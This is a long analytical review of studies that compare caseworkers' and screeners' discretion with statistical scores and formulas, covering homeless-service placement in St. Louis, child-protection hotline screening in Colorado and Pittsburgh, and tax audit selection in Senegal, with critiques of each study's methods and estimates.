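The short trees' predictions matched the actual placement in 9,481 of 12,546 cases. Pokharel and colleagues treated the other 3,065 as uses of discretion and looked closely at two groups. Caseworkers had placed 688 households in transitional housing when the tree predicted a shelter, and 749 in a shelter when the tree predicted transitional housing.

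For each household, Pokharel and colleagues took the benefit of transitional housing from Kube and colleagues' model:

benefit = chance of coming back after a shelter − chance of coming back after transitional housing

They then drew 1,000 random groups of 688 households from all those the tree would have sent to a shelter. The households that caseworkers had moved up had a higher average benefit than any of these groups. In a similar test, the average benefit of the 749 households moved down fell at the 34th percentile of the random groups, well within what chance would produce.

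Pokharel and colleagues conclude that caseworkers used discretion in a "highly sophisticated manner", raising benefits for households they moved up to transitional housing without a significant loss for those they moved down to a shelter. The second result means that the 749 households moved down lost about as much as households picked at random would have lost, not that they lost nothing. If caseworkers had been good at choosing whom to move down, they would have picked households that had little to gain from transitional housing.

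Both groups also had lower vulnerability scores than random groups, so caseworkers mostly kept to the usual decision for the most vulnerable households. One might expect this when the guidelines protect the neediest but the funding depends on results.

### Better than chance, but better than the rule?

Random overrides are the lower of the two benchmarks described earlier, and beating them doesn't show that caseworkers did better than the tree. Caseworkers did better only if the households they moved up gained more than the households they moved down lost. In the following invented example, the caseworkers beat random overrides but do worse than the tree.

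| | Average benefit of transitional housing | Effect on households coming back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 688 moved up by caseworkers | 5 points | 34 fewer |
| 749 moved down by caseworkers | 6 points | 45 more |
| 688 moved up at random | 3 points | 21 fewer |
| 749 moved down at random | 6 points | 45 more |

Compared with the tree's choices, the caseworkers' changes lead to 11 more households returning, and random changes lead to 24 more. For the real households, Pokharel and colleagues compare each group with random draws from its own pool, not with the other group, so their test can't rule out a result like this one. It also doesn't show that the gain was large, because with 688 households even a small difference can be distinguished from chance.

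It is also unclear how much of this was discretion. For the 688 households, caseworkers were departing from a rough summary of their own habits, not from anyone's recommendation of a shelter. The larger model predicted their choices much better from the same facts, which suggests many apparent exceptions were part of a more detailed routine. Pokharel and colleagues find this reassuring because it means caseworkers treated similar households alike. But it also limits how much private information could explain, since a model using only the records could predict most of what the caseworkers did.

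The benefit estimates can't reveal private information either. Suppose two women have identical records, but a caseworker learns that one has a sister who will look after her children while she trains for a job, and gives her the place in transitional housing. The model predicts the same benefit for both women, so its estimates can't show that the caseworker chose well. The higher estimated benefits of the households that caseworkers moved up must therefore come from facts in the records. A formula that used those facts well could have found the same households, or others with even higher estimated benefits.

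Caseworkers' private information may instead have distorted the estimates. The model learned from households that caseworkers had placed. If they tended to give transitional housing to the most motivated young mothers, those mothers would do well there partly because of their motivation. The model would attribute the whole improvement to the housing, and so predict a large benefit for any young mother whom a caseworker moved up. Kube and colleagues used a method designed to cope with non-random placement, but it cannot adjust for facts that nobody recorded.

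The caseworkers still deserve credit, because their exceptions in one direction agreed with these predictions, which they did not have. Replacing the caseworkers with a four-question shortcut might well make an agency's decisions worse, but the study does not show that replacing them with a better formula would.

### Placing households by predicted outcome

Kube and colleagues simulated a better formula. They took the 10,043 households that entered the system between October 2009 and December 2012 and reassigned them week by week. In each week, the computer chose the placements that minimised

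Σ pᵢⱼxᵢⱼ

where pᵢⱼ is household i's predicted chance of coming back after service j, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if the household gets that service and 0 if it doesn't. Every household had to get exactly one service, and no service could take more households than it had actually taken that week. The simulation therefore improved the matching without adding any places.

| | Households coming back |
| --- | --- |
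| Actual number | 2,765 |
| Model's prediction for the caseworkers' placements | 2,855 |
| Model's prediction for the new placements | 2,611 |

The fairest comparison is between the predictions for the old and new placements, which gives 244 fewer households coming back under the new ones, a reduction of 8.5%. Kube and colleagues also report a reduction of 5.57%, but that compares the prediction for the new placements with the actual number under the old ones.

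On average, households that the computer moved from a shelter to transitional housing became 8 percentage points less likely to come back, and those it moved the other way became 3 points more likely to. The swaps helped overall because the first group gained more than the second lost. The study of caseworkers lacks this comparison.

The model predicted that the new placements would make 35% of households better off and 21% worse off, and leave 44% unaffected. Kube and colleagues then barred any change that raised a household's predicted chance of returning to homeless services by more than 5 percentage points. This limit barely reduced the total benefit, so the agency could have used it to protect people from large losses.

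The real improvement would probably be smaller than 8.5%. The same model chose the placements and estimated the results, so a household whose benefit it had overestimated was more likely to get a place and then be counted as a success. The simulation also placed a whole week's households together, whereas a caseworker may have to place a family before knowing who else will ask for help that week. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (Moon and Guha, 2024) reviewed 57 papers and found that models for allocating places often relied on simulated data and assumptions too unrealistic for practical use.

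The first version of this work, *Allocating Interventions Based on Predicted Outcomes* (Kube, Das and Fowler, 2019), predicted that better matching would reduce the number of households returning by 27%, more than three times the later estimate. That version had records for about half as many households, and it put no limit on who could receive prevention (short-term help with keeping a home), so the computer could assign it to people who were already living in a car. The researchers' local partner later explained that caseworkers don't consider prevention for many households because of where they are living, and the 2023 version excluded about a quarter of households from it. Several other things changed between the versions, so it isn't clear how much of the drop in the estimate is due to this exclusion.

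Any caseworker would have rejected prevention for a family sleeping in a car, so human knowledge would have improved on the formula in this case. But once told, the researchers could add the exception to the formula in one line. The 2019 paper suggested that workers be allowed to override the computer's placements and that their reasons could help improve later versions. It cites a New York City screening tool that already allowed overrides.

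### The questionnaire that agencies adopted

American agencies generally did not adopt formulas of this kind. After the St. Louis study period, federal policy required communities to use a standard assessment for everyone who sought help and to set priorities based on the results. Many chose the Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT), which measures need.

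*Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) describes how Los Angeles used the questionnaire. People answer 35 questions about their housing history, risks, daily life and health, and their answers add up to a score from 0 to 17. People who scored 8 or more used to join the queue for permanent supportive housing, the most intensive service, with the highest scores first. Staff known as matchers then filled each vacancy by considering the score, what the person's caseworker had told them, and any conditions on the flat, such as being reserved for veterans.

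The tool's creators have repeatedly said that they did not design it to match people to housing. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023) points out that the tool's cut-offs and weights don't come from data on how well services worked for different people. The tool may not measure need well either. Johnston and colleagues report findings that the score did not capture people's true vulnerability and that white clients tended to score higher than others. Los Angeles has since revised the questionnaire and now uses the score to decide who is eligible, not to rank people.

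A caseworker might override such a score because it misjudges need, or because someone with a lower score would benefit more. The St. Louis results bear on the second reason. The dataset had no VI-SPDAT scores, so Pokharel and colleagues measured vulnerability with a substitute score built from the data they had. The households that caseworkers moved up had above-average estimated benefits but low substitute scores, so ranking strictly by that score would have put many of them near the back of the queue.

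Whether a caseworker should do this depends on what the places are for, and people disagree about that. Researchers from the St. Louis group ran an online experiment in which members of the public chose which of two households should get a place in transitional housing and which should go to a shelter. In the last task, participants saw only each household's predicted risk of coming back after each service, labelled low, medium or high. Of the 179 participants given no instructions about what to aim for, 67 consistently chose the household that would do worst in a shelter, and 94 consistently chose the one that would do best after transitional housing. The other 18 fitted neither description.

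Earlier exposure to predictions seems to have affected which aim people chose. Among those who fitted one of the two descriptions, 65% of people who had seen predictions in earlier tasks favoured the household that would do best, compared with 34% of those who had not. Predictions also made people more consistent. In an earlier task with ten pairs of households, people in both camps chose the household that would do better about four times when they had only written descriptions. When they also had predictions, one camp chose it about seven times and the other fewer than three.

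The household that will do best after transitional housing may not be the one that will benefit most from it, since a household with good prospects may also do well in a shelter. Favouring such households is close to what Lipsky called creaming. The experiment could not distinguish choosing the best outcome from choosing the greatest benefit, because its three risk levels were too coarse. Its participants were also not caseworkers, who may have firmer views. Even so, a manager who gives staff predictions to help them follow the agency's policy could end up changing which policy they follow. Choosing the neediest household often conflicts with choosing the one that will do best. In random draws of five households from the St. Louis records, these were different households 63% of the time.

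### Saving an override for a better case

Even an override that would help may be a mistake if it uses up something that a later household needs more. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model this as a limited budget of overrides. In each period two households compete for one place, and the rule gives it to the needier one. A caseworker can give it to the other household instead, but only a fixed number of times. The gain from doing so is

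gain = benefit to the less needy household − benefit to the needier household

or zero if that is negative. The model assumes that benefit is unrelated to need, so there is a gain in half of all cases.

The caseworker should compare the gain with what the override would be worth if she kept it. Let W(n, k) be the total gain she can expect with n cases to come and k overrides left. With n cases left, including the current one, she should override only if

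gain ≥ W(n − 1, k) − W(n − 1, k − 1)

The right-hand side is the difference that one more override would make to the remaining cases. It is larger when more cases remain and smaller when she has more overrides left.

In the simplest version, she has two cases and one override. If she saves the override for the second case, she will use it there for any gain, because no cases follow. Suppose half of cases offer a gain, and those gains average 10. Saving the override then gives an expected gain of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, so she should use it in the first case only if the gain there is at least 5, and should pass up a gain of 3 even though taking it would help.

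Suppose that each gain is equally likely to be 2 or 18. A caseworker who overrides at the first opportunity can expect ½ × 10 = 5 from the first case. Half the time she will still have the override for the second case, where it is worth 5, so her expected total is 5 + ½ × 5 = 7.5. If she follows the threshold, she uses the override in the first case only when the gain is 18, which happens a quarter of the time, and otherwise keeps it. Her expected total is then ¼ × 18 + ¾ × 5 = 8.25. If there were three cases, the threshold for the first would be 8.25.

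Waiting is worth more when a few gains are very large. In the table, gains average 10 in every row, so the threshold is always 5.

| Size of the gain, when there is one | Chance of overriding in the first case | Expected total if she takes the first gain | Expected total if she follows the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 10 | 50% | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 or 18, equally often | 25% | 7.5 | 8.25 |
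| 2 nine times in ten, 82 once in ten | 5% | 7.5 | 8.85 |

In the last row, most gains are too small to justify an override, and the average is high only because of the rare case with a gain of 82. A caseworker who has already used her override on a gain of 2 can't help when that case arrives. If every gain is 10, a caseworker has no reason to wait for a better case.

How often she should override depends on the relative sizes of the gains, not their overall size. If every gain in the table were ten times as large, the threshold would rise to 50 and she would override just as often. Pokharel and colleagues prove that this holds at every stage of the problem, for any number of cases and overrides, as long as the distribution of benefits keeps its shape.

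The model makes it harder to judge officials by how often they override a score. A caseworker who rarely does so may be deferring to the score, or she may be waiting for a case where an override would do much more good.

The model assumes that caseworkers know the exact gain in each case, but the St. Louis studies leave it uncertain how well caseworkers can judge benefit. Caseworkers in St. Louis also had no fixed number of overrides. Pokharel and colleagues have in mind looser limits, such as the number of available places, staff time and how many exceptions a manager will accept.

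They compare the model with placements in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, again using short decision trees as a proxy for the rule. The odds that a caseworker's placement differed from the tree's prediction were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and they were higher in October, when the federal budget year begins, than in most other months. In the model, caseworkers use discretion early like this if very large gains are rare or absent. But weekend staff shortages could also leave difficult cases for Monday, and the researchers present the calendar results only as a description of when caseworkers used discretion.

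Vacancies had a clearer effect. The number of households leaving transitional housing in a week typically varied by about four. When that many more households had left in the previous week, the odds of a caseworker moving someone down to a shelter were 19% lower and the odds of moving someone up were 10% higher, though the second estimate is only marginally significant. The model predicts this pattern because an override requires giving up less when a place is free. Pokharel and colleagues treat it as a consistency check, since caseworkers could respond to scarcity without managing a budget.

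They also argue that availability alone can't explain the pattern, because the analysis takes the tree's prediction into account. This is unconvincing because the tree predicts a placement without knowing whether a place is free. When transitional housing is full, a household that the tree would place there has to go to a shelter or wait, whatever the caseworker thinks. If it goes to a shelter, the analysis counts that as a discretionary decision. Kube and colleagues note that agencies in this period served eligible households in the order they came, so an unknown number of the 749 households moved down may have been moved only because they arrived when no place was free. That would also explain why, as a group, they looked so much like households picked at random.

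## Child protection hotlines: which reports to investigate

Unlike the caseworkers in St. Louis, child protection teams in several American counties have an official score to follow or depart from. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county that tested whether seeing the score helped teams protect children.

American child protection agencies receive about four million calls a year and can't visit every family. In the Colorado county, three or four teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to review new reports. One member looks up the family's history with the agency and any criminal cases while another takes notes. The team must then agree either to send an investigator or to close the report. If they close it, the family often never learns that anyone reported them. Teams investigate about 30% of reports.

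In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) timed similar meetings in Douglas County, also in Colorado. Each report took only 12 minutes on average, including about three on the family's history, four and a half on the report itself and three on the initial discussion. Many reports left out important details or came from a parent in the middle of a divorce, and a long family history could make it harder to see what mattered.

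The score runs from 1 to 20 and predicts how likely the agency is to remove the child from home within two years. The team that designed the Pittsburgh tool also designed this one, which relies mostly on the household's past dealings with child protection. In the trial county, the chance of removal was below 0.5% for children who scored 1, 14% for those who scored 15, and 48% for those who scored 20. The tool's accuracy at ranking children by risk is 0.76, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

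State computers calculate the score without the new report, because they never receive its text. A team therefore can't follow the score alone. State law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history, and it forbids one if the allegation doesn't amount to abuse or neglect, however high the score.

### What the trial found

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. When a household was first reported during the trial, a computer randomly assigned whether the team could see its children's scores, and that assignment applied to any later reports. Teams didn't have to use the scores, but they wrote them in their notes for 73% of the children whose scores they could see, so they consulted them at least that often.

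Grimon and Mills measured outcomes with statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after the report, because removals, which the agency itself decides on, would be a poor measure of success. Their index of harm averages six kinds of visit that doctors and researchers associate with maltreatment, including injuries, avoidable emergency visits and exposure to drugs. The table shows the main results, with 95% intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

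| Outcome per child | Without the score | Change with the score | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Injury admissions | 0.166 | −0.034 (−21%) | −0.071 to +0.003 |
| High-priority admissions | 0.543 | −0.069 (−13%) | −0.153 to +0.015 |
| Visits related to drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −0.034 (−44%) | −0.069 to +0.001 |
| Index of harm, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.050 | −0.099 to −0.001 |
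| Share of children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | −0.9 points (−60%) | −1.5 to −0.3 points |

Teams with the score did not investigate more families overall, so extra visits don't explain the improvement. Injury admissions fell by 21%, with a confidence interval from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. The size of the benefit is therefore very uncertain, and the result for injuries alone doesn't quite rule out chance.

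All six measures fell, so some real benefit is likely. The strongest results are for the index and for the children in its worst 1%, but Grimon and Mills had registered only the six separate measures in advance. Other ways of building the index gave similar results, though some were weaker. New reports about the same children fell by only about 5%, which could easily be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect even a large change in removals.

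One check suggests that the score itself made the difference. For 11% of the children in the group with scores, the system was down when the team tried to look up the score. Those children did about as well as the control group, although there were probably only about 250 of them.

Grimon and Mills did not design the tool, but Rhema Vaithianathan, who led its development, helps run the research programme their study belongs to.

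### Better results without following the score

Without the score, teams investigated high and low scorers at about the same rate, and showing them the score barely changed this. The result therefore can't be explained by teams with the score investigating more of the high scorers.

A team may have good reasons not to investigate when a child has a high score. The new allegation may be trivial. Another visit might also add little if the family already has a caseworker or the agency has just investigated. In the previous year, 30% of the children with the highest score had been through an investigation.

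Teams seem to have changed which children they picked at a given score. Suppose two children both score 20 and have long histories. One has a caseworker who visits every week, and the other has a mother whose new boyfriend moved in last month. A team that spends most of its 12 minutes piecing together old records might investigate the first child. A team that can see at a glance that both histories are bad might spend the time on what is new and investigate the second. Both teams would visit the same share of high scorers.

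Two of the trial's results support this. Among children whose reports the team closed, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had the score (the 95% interval just includes zero), which suggests that teams with the score were closing the reports of safer children. When teams sent an investigator, the investigator found an injury in about 11% of cases if the team had the score and 6% if it did not. Investigators did not normally see the score, so they probably weren't just looking harder.

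It is less certain that better selection explains the whole fall in harm. Because of random assignment, the two groups of children faced about the same risks at the start. If fewer of the children left uninvestigated came to harm, teams must have investigated some endangered children whose reports they would otherwise have closed, and total harm falls only if those investigations protected them. Teams closed the reports of 70% of children, so an improvement of 0.06 among them amounts to about 0.04 per child in the whole trial, while total harm fell by 0.05. If these figures are exact, better selection explains the whole fall only if investigations prevented all of the extra harm that the added children would otherwise have suffered, and slightly more. Both figures are imprecise, so investigations may have achieved less than that, but a large part of the fall could also have come from something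 else or from chance.

Grimon and Mills also compared a thousand random subgroups of children. In subgroups where the children left alone had done better by one standard deviation, the whole subgroup had done better by 0.72. But the children left alone make up 70% of all children, so luck in who ends up in each subgroup would produce a figure of about 0.7 by itself. This makes the result weak support for their conclusion that better selection reduced harm.

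The teams' notes give some idea of how the score affected discussions. Teams that saw the score were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". Grimon and Mills conclude that the score shifted teams' attention to facts it did not contain, such as how the family's situation had changed. The shifts are small, and a program that predicted from the notes whether a team had seen the score did only slightly better than chance (0.55 against 0.5).

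The pattern of the gains is more persuasive. Almost all of the reduction in harm was among children with complicated cases, where the notes expressed uncertainty, the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes or the child had recently been in hospital. A quick summary of the family's history should save the most effort in those cases. The teams already had access to nearly everything in the score, so the tool helped mainly by summarizing information they would otherwise have had to read through.

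Grimon and Mills also suggest that teams considered how much an investigation would help a child, as well as the child's risk. This would explain why teams ignored many high scores and still did better. But nobody measured how much each child gained from an investigation, and teams could have achieved the same results by judging risk alone, using the new report as well as the history.

### What the score alone might have achieved

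A trial that gives some teams access to a score can't by itself show whether they do better than the score alone would. That comparison needs a third group of families whose cases are decided by score alone, which the law didn't allow. Grimon and Mills therefore used the control group, where teams had decided without the score, to estimate what would have happened under the score alone. They ranked those children by score and supposed that the agency had investigated the top 30%, the same share as before. Each child then falls into one of four groups.

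| Team's actual decision | Score's decision | Harm under the score alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigate | Investigate | As recorded |
| Close | Close | As recorded |
| Investigate | Close | As recorded, assuming that the investigation had made no difference |
| Close | Investigate | As recorded, less an assumed benefit R |

For a child in the last row, the estimate is

harm = max(y − R, h₀)

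where y is the harm recorded for that child and h₀ is the score on the index of a child with no relevant hospital visits, so that an investigation can't prevent more harm than there was. Grimon and Mills repeated the calculation for a range of values of R.

These assumptions favour the score. The assumptions are that an investigation helps the children only the score picked but not the children only the team picked, so the score alone can't come out worse than the teams that worked without it.

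Even so, teams with the score did slightly better than the score alone as long as R was below one standard deviation, though the difference was well within the margin of error. A limit of one standard deviation is generous, because the children whom the agency placed in foster care during the trial had an index only 0.46 standard deviations higher than the rest.

The paper concludes that people and the score together did better than either would have done alone, which is complementarity. The trial supports the claim that people did better with the score than without it. But people using the score were only statistically tied with an estimate of how the score would have done alone, and that estimate is biased in the score's favor. If investigations helped the children the teams chose, the score alone would have done worse than estimated, so complementarity is the more likely reading, but the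 trial doesn't establish it.

This rule is also easy to beat because it ignores the allegation. It would leave a child at home despite a clear report of sexual abuse if the family had no history. A formula that also used the type of allegation would be harder to beat. Grimon and Mills calculated that a rule that perfectly predicted which children would be harmed could do better than the teams if an investigation reduced harm by more than half a standard deviation. There may be room for a better rule, though no real one will come close to perfect prediction.

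They suggest that keeping some facts out of the score may even have helped, because workers knew exactly which facts it lacked and where their own judgement mattered. The trial used only one version of the tool, so it could not test this.

Grimon and Mills also provide more direct evidence on overrides. They looked at children whose reports were closed but who would have been investigated if the agency had to investigate every child with a very high score. Among those who scored 20, average harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the norm when the team did not have the score, and 0.1 above when it did. The drop is only marginally significant (p = 0.07), but it suggests that when teams saw a score of 20 and still closed the report, the child usually went on to do about as well as average. A compulsory rule would therefore have added investigations of many endangered children before the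 county had the tool, but of few afterwards.

### Racial gaps

Critics of these tools fear that a score built on past decisions will repeat the biases in those decisions. The trial's results are somewhat reassuring, but they provide very little evidence about Black children, who made up under 4% of the sample.

Without the score, teams investigated Black children in the lower half of the risk range about 60 percentage points more often than other children in that half. With the score, the gap nearly disappeared. This large change comes from a sample with only 170 Black children, and the smallest group in the comparison had 23. Because siblings usually get the same decision, those 23 children may represent only about 14 separate decisions. Across all risk levels, the estimated fall in investigations of Black children was 13 percentage points, which was too imprecise to distinguish from no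 change.

The gaps in harm between children of different races, ethnic groups, sexes and incomes shrank by 50% to 80%, but none of these changes is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant combined result, but this was due to an error in how a statistical program handled the four comparisons. For ethnicity, sex and income, the data make it unlikely that the gaps widened.

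Grimon and Mills also estimated that relying on the score alone would have meant investigating Hispanic children and children from families on food stamps significantly more often than the unaided teams did, with no sign that this would have protected the children better.

Cheng and colleagues found similar evidence in four years of screening decisions from Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh (*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, 2022). If the county had followed the score alone, it would have investigated Black children 20 percentage points more often than white children. The gap was 9 points in the decisions made by screeners, who could see the score. In interviews, the screeners said they looked at the family's whole situation and adjusted for what the tool got wrong.

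A smaller gap does not prove that the screeners were correcting a bias, because random decisions would also narrow it. Suppose a score would select 60% of Black children and 40% of white children. Screeners who followed it half the time and tossed a coin the rest would investigate 55% and 45%, cutting the gap from 20 points to 10 without any insight into the families. To tell whether screeners were correcting a bias or deciding at random, one would need to know whether the children whom the score selected but the screeners did not investigate were safe. The same caution applies to the Colorado estimate of what the score alone would have done, since the teams there hardly followed the score.

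The tool may also have narrowed the earlier racial gap. Haim and Vaithianathan cite a study by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, which found that racial gaps in investigations and removals in Allegheny County shrank under the tool. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' result, because screeners with the score could have a smaller gap than either screeners without it or the score alone. The Colorado estimates show this pattern for Black children.

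### When the score was wrong

A software fault in Allegheny County made it possible to test whether screeners notice a bad score. The program had miscalculated some of the inputs to the score, so screeners saw a number that was too high or too low for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova worked out the correct scores and compared how screeners reacted to right and wrong ones.

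Screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. This was true even for the highest scores, where the county required an investigation unless a supervisor approved an exception. The screeners did not know about the errors, so they must have been responding to something else, probably the family's records or the call. This is good evidence that they were not just deferring to the score.

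We can't tell whether screeners' overrides helped overall without knowing how often they also rejected correct scores. In an invented example, 50 of every 1,000 scores are faulty, and screeners reject 30 of those (60%) and 190 of the 950 correct ones (20%).

| | Scores | Rejected | Share rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Sound | 950 | 190 | 20% |

These screeners are three times as likely to reject a miscalculated score as a correctly calculated one, but more than six in seven of the scores they reject have no calculation error. Some of those rejections could be good decisions, since a correctly calculated score can be a poor guide to a particular child. But if most were mistakes, the county would have done better to have the screeners follow the score and have a programmer fix the fault.

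The case for keeping people involved is strongest when a tool is faulty and the agency doesn't know it. A fault can affect every family with a certain kind of record, and a screener who keeps seeing scores that make no sense may be the first to notice. The agency learns of the fault only if it examines why screeners override the tool.

### Less encouraging results elsewhere

Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman ran a separate randomised trial of a similar tool in Douglas County. According to Grimon and Mills, it found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. But the pandemic disrupted the trial, and it was too small to show whether children came to less harm. It also assigned the score to teams by the day, so a family might come up without the score one month and with it the next, which made the score's effect harder to measure. The trial therefore neither confirms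 nor contradicts the Colorado gains.

Recordings of the Douglas County meetings show more clearly how little a score can matter. Eiermann and colleagues transcribed 41 meetings that dealt with 207 reports, some with access to the score and some without. They found that the score changed the decision on only two reports. In one, the team had decided to close a report of physical abuse, saw a score of 16, and reconsidered whether the child's cuts came from scratching. In the other, the team had closed a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. A score of 20 made one member uneasy, and they asked the colleagues handling that case to look into the new allegation.

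Otherwise, teams welcomed a score that matched their own view ("If your decision is supported, and it's not the opposite [...] you're good") and explained away one that didn't. They ignored most scores in the middle of the range. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number". The workers could see the chance of removal for each score, but they talked only about the number from 1 to 20. The chance was below 5% for scores under 9 and 35% for a score of 20.

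Some of the teams' reasons for disagreeing with the score were sound. They closed four reports partly because the family was already in touch with a social worker or a parent had been referred to a drug counsellor, which the score might not reflect. In another case, they thought the score was counting old allegations against a biological parent with whom the child did not stay overnight. Other reasons were guesses about how the tool worked. Several workers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the tool did not use those records. The transcripts don't record what happened to the children, so nobody can say how often the teams were right to stick to their view.

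The order of events may explain part of the difference between the two counties. In Douglas County, teams had instructions to reach a view before looking at the score. In Grimon and Mills's county, someone read out the score after the allegation and before the team deliberated. A team that is still deciding can use the score to guide its discussion, but a team that has already made up its mind has to admit a mistake to use it. No study has yet varied the order. The recordings also date from soon after the tool was introduced, when staff knew little about it.

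In Douglas County, as in the other county, a high score did not make an investigation more likely. Eiermann and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that the tool had little influence. But Grimon and Mills found the same pattern in a trial where harm to children fell, so a score isn't necessarily useless when decisions don't follow it.

Haim and Vaithianathan studied about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023 from a large county in the western United States, where teams could see the score only in morning sessions. They found that teams with the score investigated fewer low-risk reports and sent more of those they did investigate to a less intrusive track, on which the caseworker doesn't have to make a formal finding of abuse. The effects were small, and they faded even though teams looked at the score increasingly often. Workers may have learned from it or stopped taking it seriously.

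This is weak evidence in either direction. The paper says that it compares the change over time in morning sessions with the change in afternoon sessions, but later says that unreliable timestamps made that comparison impossible. Morning and afternoon teams also saw somewhat different reports. The results are also inconsistent. In one table, the children whose teams used the score were about 3 percentage points less likely to be the subject of another report within two years. In another, with a smaller sample, they were 5 points more likely. The paper says that the score did not lead to more investigations of high-risk reports, but its most detailed estimates imply an increase of about 5 points for the second-highest of its five risk categories.

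Workers also seem to have reacted to the screen's design. The tool coloured scores from green to red, and reports just above the line between orange and red were more likely to be investigated than those just below it, although their risk was almost the same. The opposite happened at the line between the two lowest categories, probably by chance.

Haim and Vaithianathan point out that the score predicted removals within two years much better than the teams' decisions did. They suggest that agencies might require an investigation for every high score unless the team gives a reason against it. But a team isn't trying to predict removals. If it investigates a family and the visit leads to help that keeps the child safely at home, the decision counts as a bad prediction. The comparison also favours the score because removals generally follow an investigation, so a child whose report the team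 wrongly closed may never appear among them. Without hospital records or another independent measure of harm, the study can't show whether the teams that ignored the score were making mistakes or, like those in Grimon and Mills's trial, choosing children for reasons the score left out.

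## Tax audits, pollution inspections and cash aid where records are poor

The designers of the Pittsburgh and Colorado scores had years of county records. In many poorer countries, a tax office or welfare agency has much less information about a firm or household, but its staff or the neighbours may know a lot. Discretion should have its best chance of improving on a statistical rule in such places. Researchers have tested this with tax audits in Senegal, pollution inspections in Gujarat, India, and cash aid in Indonesian villages.

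### Tax audits in Senegal

*How to Target Enforcement at Scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates that Senegal fails to collect 23% of the value added tax due and close to 63% of income taxes. Until 2017, inspectors alone chose which firms to audit, using rules of thumb, such as leaving out small firms and firms audited recently, but no formula.

There are two main kinds of audit. In a desk audit, one inspector checks a firm's tax returns at the office, often without the firm knowing. In a full audit, a team visits the firm's premises and can request information for up to 12 months. From 2018, the researchers and the tax authority used a risk score to select some of the audits. Inspectors chose half of the full audits, and the other half were selected by risk score. For desk audits, each inspector chose 45% of her own cases, 45% were selected by risk score, and 10%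 were drawn at random.

The score combined two kinds of warning sign. The first was a discrepancy between a firm's return and what others had reported about it, such as customs records, payments from state bodies or the returns of its trading partners. The second was an anomaly in the firm's figures compared with those of similar firms. The researchers kept the formula simple so that inspectors could understand it, and they had few past audit results on which to train a machine learning model. Third-party information was available for only about 28% of taxpayers, though the share was higher among large firms.

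The inspectors did better than the score. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that audits selected by the score were 17 percentage points less likely to take place, detected 47% less evasion and were less cost-effective. An earlier summary by Brockmeyer described the score-selected audits as faster and less demanding of staff, which is compatible with this result. For example, if an audit costs 20% less but finds 47% less evasion, it detects about a third less evasion per pound spent.

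Letting a formula choose the firms did not reduce corruption either. The same inspectors still carried out the audits, so a dishonest one could still offer to overlook what he found in exchange for a bribe, even though he could no longer choose to spare a friend or seek a bribe by threatening a firm with an audit.

It is uncertain how large the inspectors' advantage was, because the estimates changed a lot as the researchers revised the study. In 2022, they reported that inspectors were 4 points less likely to start audits selected by the score, and that these audits, once started, were 5 points less likely to uncover evasion. The sums demanded from firms did not differ significantly. A later abstract by Bachas and colleagues put the shortfall in detected evasion at 89%, while *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 47%.

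Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) reran the code for a World Bank review, also titled *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, and reproduced every table and figure in the main text. Their check makes a simple mistake in the final version unlikely, but it can't show whether the researchers analysed the data in the best way. A few huge cases often account for much of the evasion a tax office detects, so the average can change a lot depending on how researchers treat them. The score did not detect more evasion overall than the inspectors in any of these versions.

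Part of the inspectors' advantage probably came from choosing larger firms. In the 2022 analysis, the firms they chose had revenues 50% to 80% higher than those selected by the score, and the payments demanded were about the same share of turnover in both groups. If evasion grows in proportion to turnover, the difference in size alone would mean 33% to 44% less evasion per firm among those selected by the score (1 − 1/1.5 and 1 − 1/1.8). Turnover is on the tax return, so picking large firms takes no local knowledge. The score ranked firms only against comparable ones, which helps to find suspicious returns but not necessarily large sums. The authority could have changed how the score ranked firms without giving inspectors any discretion.

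### Better choices or less effort

The same inspectors audited both the firms they had chosen and the firms the score had chosen. They may have found less evasion at the score's firms because those firms evaded less, or because the inspectors didn't try as hard there. Managers pressed inspectors to treat both groups alike, but the law barred the researchers from changing inspectors' pay, so inspectors got no reward for doing so.

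When inspectors skip an audit, they in effect override the score. The effect of the skipped audits on total evasion depends on how often inspectors completed the audits they had chosen themselves. The table shows the calculation for three possible completion rates, assuming that the 47% covers all selected cases, including those that nobody audited, and that the skipped firms were evading about as much as the others.

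| Share of their own cases that inspectors audit | Share of the score's cases that they audit | Loss from skipped audits alone | Further shortfall per completed audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 23% | 43% | 8% |
| 60% | 43% | 28% | 26% |
| 80% | 63% | 21% | 33% |

The two losses multiply, so in the second row the score's cases yield 0.72 × 0.74, or 53%, of what the inspectors' cases yield. Skipped audits could explain the whole gap only if inspectors audited at most about 36% of their own cases. If the 47% counts only completed audits, skipped audits are a further loss.

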